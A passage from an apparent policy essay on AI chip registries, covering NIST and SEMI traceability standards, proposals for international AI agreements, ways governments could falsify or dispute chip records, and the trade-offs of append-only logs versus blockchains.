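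The links point backward, so a customer can trace where a product came from, but an investigator who starts with TSMC's make record can't follow them to find out where the chip went. The draft lists a "transfer" record, which could cover resales such as Meranti's sale to its broker, only as an idea for future research, along with a record for disposal.

Digital signatures are optional in the draft. Pease and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on honest contributors and "trusted data repositories". Each industry would choose its own storage technology, so a group of chip companies could use an append-only log with witnesses.

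In its comments on the draft, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected to storing sensitive data in a central repository. It warned that someone could use bulk queries to map a company's sales volume, suppliers and customers. It also complained that the draft overlooked distributors and companies that design chips without making them, both of which are essential to tracing Nvidia's products.

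The association would prefer a system that holds only links to data, with each company keeping its own data. This would protect trade secrets but leave each company as the only keeper of its own records. Storing a salted hash beside each link would let others detect a later change without seeing the data. The association's proposed limits on queries would be harder to reconcile with monitors, which download every entry.

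NIST finished the framework in September 2026. The final version, Pease, Wallace and colleagues' *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, uses cryptographically verifiable links, requires no central repository and lets companies disclose only the necessary data. According to NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework*, demonstration software was still under review at the time of the release. NIST intends to use the software for research in a controlled laboratory, so it is not yet ready to track commercial shipments.

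SEMI, an industry association for the electronics supply chain, has standards that address narrower problems. Its *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (T23) provides for an identifier that stays with a chip from manufacturing to the finished system, so that companies can investigate failures and performance. Another standard, E142, describes how to record which dies went into which package and circuit board, and could supply the missing table linking TSMC's dies to Nvidia's products.

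SEMI also began work on a standard for recording the chain of custody between companies, which would be the most useful standard for a chip registry. But Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that SEMI decided to build consensus with companies and other standards bodies first. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) reports that Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, speaking at a 2025 industry conference, called for an immutable record of every major step from wafer to distribution, checked by independent auditors. SEMI has not made this a requirement.

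Companies discussed the obstacles at a NIST workshop in January 2026. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that participants were willing to agree on shared standards but reluctant to reveal proprietary data or replace their internal systems. The participants could not agree on who should pay. One group of cloud and chip companies wanted to settle on a minimum set of data within six months, then test it in a trial that would also estimate the added cost.

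In May 2026 NIST expected to start work on a prototype within a couple of months and to hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027. It had not decided whether the prototype would cover the whole supply chain or only one segment. NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* lists speakers for the January meeting from companies including AMD, Intel, Google and Microsoft, but none from Nvidia or TSMC.

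## Chip registries in proposals for international AI agreements

The United States can enforce its export controls with a chip registry that only Americans trust. If it agreed with China to limit AI training, both countries would have to trust the same registry, even though each could influence part of the data. Nvidia, which is subject to American law, and Huawei, which is subject to Chinese law, would each supply their own sales figures.

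### When a whole supply chain can lie together

Most checks in earlier proposals work because sellers, buyers and manufacturers have different interests, so one company's lie contradicts another's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, considers a harder case, in which a government coordinates its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against whoever is checking its compliance.

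Suppose a factory makes 50,000 AI chips and sends 10,000 of them to a secret government project. The government orders the factory to report 40,000, the project to report nothing, and customs officers to sign matching papers, so the false records all agree.

Scher and Thiergart also design verification against governments that might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want it to make violations many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

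A rival could also use the registry to frame a country that had complied with the agreement. If the registry correctly listed 40,000 chips at a Chinese data center in March, a bribed administrator could later add 5,000 invented serial numbers to the March entries. Inspectors would then conclude that 5,000 chips were missing. With an append-only log, China could disprove the charge if it had saved the log's root hash from March.

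Verifying an agreement on AI chips also depends more on records than verifying nuclear arms control does. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that nuclear material is radioactive and detectable at borders, while AI chips are not. Customs officers inspecting a shipment of chips therefore have to rely largely on its paperwork.

### Who would keep the registry

Scher and Thiergart describe a chip registry run by a central regulator. Chip owners and data center operators would register their chips and where they are located, and each sale would require an update with the new owner and address. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, which means they know of no major technological hurdle. But they assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their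 estimates.

The estimate is plausible for the software, since a basic registry is a list of serial numbers, owners and addresses. Rival governments might need longer to agree on who appoints the regulator's staff. If the regulator held the only copy of the registry, each government would have to trust administrators whom the other might have recruited. The regulator could reduce that problem by sending both governments a new root every week.

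*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip registry kept by an international technical body. The registry would be part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls to stop anyone from training AI models with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Chipmakers would report their production volumes, chip specifications and sales so that governments could see where computing power was building up.

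Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a group decide which chips must be registered and coordinate the registry's introduction. The group could include NIST, the European Union's trade department and the "Chip 4" countries (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan), but they do not list China. Allies could start sooner without China, and Al Ramiah and colleagues think a registry could begin as a voluntary arrangement. But China would have little reason to trust a registry designed by the United States, its main rival, and US partners.

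Baker and colleagues leave the choice of institution open. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons directly, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance for many countries at once. Countries may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal secrets or sabotage equipment, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services. As a compromise, a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. It could also hire them to administer its registry.

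In proposals for international AI agreements, a chip registry is one possible way for countries to declare who owns their computing power. A country could declare whole clusters instead, but listing individual chips makes the declarations easier to verify.

In their main text, Baker and colleagues do not specify who would hold copies of the registry, but they describe a facility that two rivals could share. In this "trusted cluster", the verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, while the inspected country controls what information leaves the building. The cluster is mainly for testing AI models without leaking them, but they say the same technology could protect declarations of chip ownership. The inspected country could then prevent leaks but not edits by the verifier's staff, so it would still want to save the log's roots.

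Ansari's paper rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware and puts chip registries in the "near-term" group, meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. Analysts can already use customs data to look for suspicious trade routes. Ansari considers registries a good fit for a treaty because they resemble the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material, and wants countries to begin coordinating registry standards now. The paper does not name an operator for the registry or discuss copies of it.

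A registry is urgent because governments can impose rules on advanced chips more easily while only a few companies can make them. Ansari estimates that this advantage could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. Each year without a registry also adds chips that someone will have to find later.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose sending international inspectors to data centers to count chips and confirm that a random sample of the expected ones is there. Between visits, security cameras and jointly monitored gates would show whether chips had left. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed similar monitoring at the gates of some missile factories.

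Tallies of the chips passing through the gates could also provide a second record to check the registry against. If a data center starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 3,000 and ships out 500, it should have 42,500. If an administrator later altered the registry's starting figure, it would no longer match the gate tallies, and if both governments kept their own tallies, she would have to change those too to hide the change. Each government would then hold an independent record of the other's declared sites without a copy of the whole registry.

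A data center's electricity use gives a rougher check on how many chips it holds. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a data center that declared that many but drew 143 megawatts might be hiding another 10,000. The comparison is harder if the site mixes old chips with newer, more efficient ones, or AI chips with other kinds. Scher and Thiergart suggest simplifying monitoring by moving AI chips into a small number of data centers, where their current owners could keep using them.

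The first count of AI chips would be the hardest, because millions are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. Scher and Thiergart think new laws and the small number of chip producers could help locate a significant fraction of them. An append-only log would preserve that first list, so a country that hid chips at the start could not later add them to the original declaration.

The plan from Al Ramiah and colleagues relies more on documents. Inspectors would compare the registry with factory production logs, customs and shipping papers, and large cloud companies' purchase records. Certified third parties would audit the data centers that hold the chips, sometimes without warning. Either the international body or national regulators could inspect production and sales. National regulators would be cheaper to organize, but a regulator that took orders from a cheating government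 could approve false figures.

Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. They also propose six "layers" of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a country would have to defeat all six to be sure of avoiding detection.

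Whistleblowers could be especially useful for a registry. Under this proposal, employees could confidentially view some of their employer's declarations. A technician who had helped load 10,000 chips onto trucks would notice if the declaration still listed the chips as being in the building.

Whistleblower programs work best when a violation needs many accomplices. Developing a large AI model can involve hundreds of people or more. GPT-4's developers publicly listed 287 contributors, and Gemini's listed 1,254. However, one person may be able to change an old entry in an ordinary database, and that person is unlikely to report herself. The technicians who ran the hidden chips could still come forward, but they might not know what the registry had listed a year earlier.

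Ansari treats physical inspection as a separate mechanism that is available now but too labor-intensive for continuous monitoring. The paper also lists registry inconsistencies among the signs that a government has tampered with its chips. For example, a government might replace 1,000 registered chips with modified ones that hide what they compute. The new chips' serial numbers would not match the registry, unless the government could change the registry as well.

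### Disputes over an old entry

If inspectors find 40,000 chips in a building and the registry lists 45,000, the host government may say that someone has altered the registry. A recount would not show whether this is true, so the inspectors would need another way to check before accusing the government of moving 5,000 chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe no mechanism for disputes of this kind. The closest is the challenge inspection, a surprise inspection of one member at another's request, which is borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could find hidden chips but would not reveal who had edited the registry.

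They also cite the discrepancies the IAEA found in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the 1990s. The agency could identify them only because it had a declaration to compare with its own findings. If a government could revise its old declarations to fit each new finding, it would never appear to have lied.

Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, request a temporary shutdown of a cluster or impose partial penalties. A verifier could also use the first steps for a contested registry entry, though Baker and colleagues do not describe a separate procedure for one in the main text.

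Baker and colleagues' method for assigning blame makes the dates of entries more important. When a company breaks an international rule, its government may or may not have been involved. They suggest expecting the government to discover and report the violation before the international verifier does. The government would look innocent if it reported the violation and complicit if it stayed silent. A guilty government would therefore want to insert a backdated report as soon as inspectors discovered the violation. In an append-only log, no root published before the discovery would cover that report.

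The proposals do address deletion in another kind of record, the certificates that AI chips could sign to show what they had computed. Each chip could securely count the certificates it had issued. If a chip's counter read 1,000 and its owner produced 997, the verifier would know that three were missing. A registry's signed root serves a similar purpose when it includes the number of entries.

Ansari does not discuss disputes over registry entries, and Scher and Thiergart place enforcement outside the scope of their report.

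### Who would run a blockchain

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a registry shared by many countries could use "blockchain-based chip serialization" to make registered chips traceable across borders. They also want chipmakers to record each batch of wafers on a "potentially blockchain-based" ledger, but they describe a "tamper-resistant, centralized database" for the ownership history of finished chips. Together, these records are meant to form a tamper-resistant audit trail from factory to data center.

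They do not say what kind of blockchain they mean, who would run it, whether each country would get a copy, or how the central database would resist tampering. Ansari writes that they "propose" blockchain serialization, which is slightly stronger than the original wording. Ansari does not add a design.

A chip may pass through four countries on its way to a data center, and no country's customs agency sees the whole journey. A shared record could connect the stages without putting one government in charge. Whether it does so depends on who runs the nodes, the computers that store the record and jointly approve new entries.

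If the international body ran all the nodes, the log would still have a single custodian. If the Chip 4 governments ran them, China would have no vote and no copy of the log. Chipmakers could run them, but they would be approving records of their own sales, and a government could pressure the chipmakers on its territory. An agreement between two rival countries would need nodes in both, and in several other countries that neither controls.

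Suppose ten governments each run one node, and five usually side with Washington and five with Beijing. They would have to consider how many members it takes to show outsiders two different versions of the registry, and how many could stop it by refusing to vote. If *k* of *n* members must approve each entry, the first number is again 2*k* − *n*, and the second is *n* − *k* + 1.

| Approvals required out of ten | Members needed to create two approved versions | Members needed to block new entries |
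|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

If seven approvals are required, either bloc of five could create two versions of the registry, provided it kept the other members from comparing their versions. Requiring eight would prevent this but would let any three governments block new entries. If the agreement also required registration before delivery, those three could hold up every AI chip shipment in the world. Under every rule in the table, a bloc of five could block new entries.

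An append-only log with ten witnesses requires much the same choice of numbers. But a blockchain's members, who vote on the entries themselves, could reject a second sale of the same chip, or a transfer that the buyer had not signed. They could also stop an official from leaving out an inconvenient entry. Suppose China reports that 500 chips have burned in a fire, and the keeper of an ordinary log never adds the report. China could show that it had received no inclusion proof, but it could not force the keeper to add the report. On a blockchain, the other members could approve the entry anyway.

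Voting also gives rivals more opportunities to obstruct. If a witness refuses to sign a valid root, its bad faith is fairly obvious, because anyone with the same consistency proof can repeat its calculation. But a blockchain member could say it doubted that the fire had happened, and the others might be unable to tell whether the doubt was sincere. Someone would have to inspect the burned chips to confirm the fire.

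### What ten copies would reveal

If each node held a full, unencrypted copy, ten governments would know where each country's data centers were, how many chips they held and who had supplied them.

Baker and colleagues consider records of ownership less sensitive than records of use, which would include AI models and the code behind them. They acknowledge that an enemy could use a list of data centers to choose military targets. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that countries can protect data centers through deterrence and physical shielding. This is a good reply for governments, but not for companies such as Nvidia, which could not deter a rival chipmaker from using its customer list.

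Encryption would hide the entries only while the keys stayed secret. If someone stole the keys in 2035, a rival government could read every entry in its copy since the registry began, and nobody could take that copy back.

Encryption also weakens the case for a blockchain, because members who cannot read an entry cannot easily check whether the seller owned the chip. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could restore some such checks, but members would have to agree on a much more complicated system. Ansari also warns that privacy-preserving methods, including zero-knowledge proofs, involve trade-offs between privacy and the strength of verification.

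Two rivals could avoid most of this if each kept an append-only log of the chips on its own territory and acted as a witness for the other's log. China would store the roots of the American log without seeing American customers' names, and the United States would do the same for the Chinese log. Inspectors could pick entry numbers at random, request those entries with inclusion proofs, and visit the chips. Neither government could rewrite its old entries without the other noticing. Both would have to record any chip that moved between the two countries, so if one government left a chip out, its log would contradict the other's.
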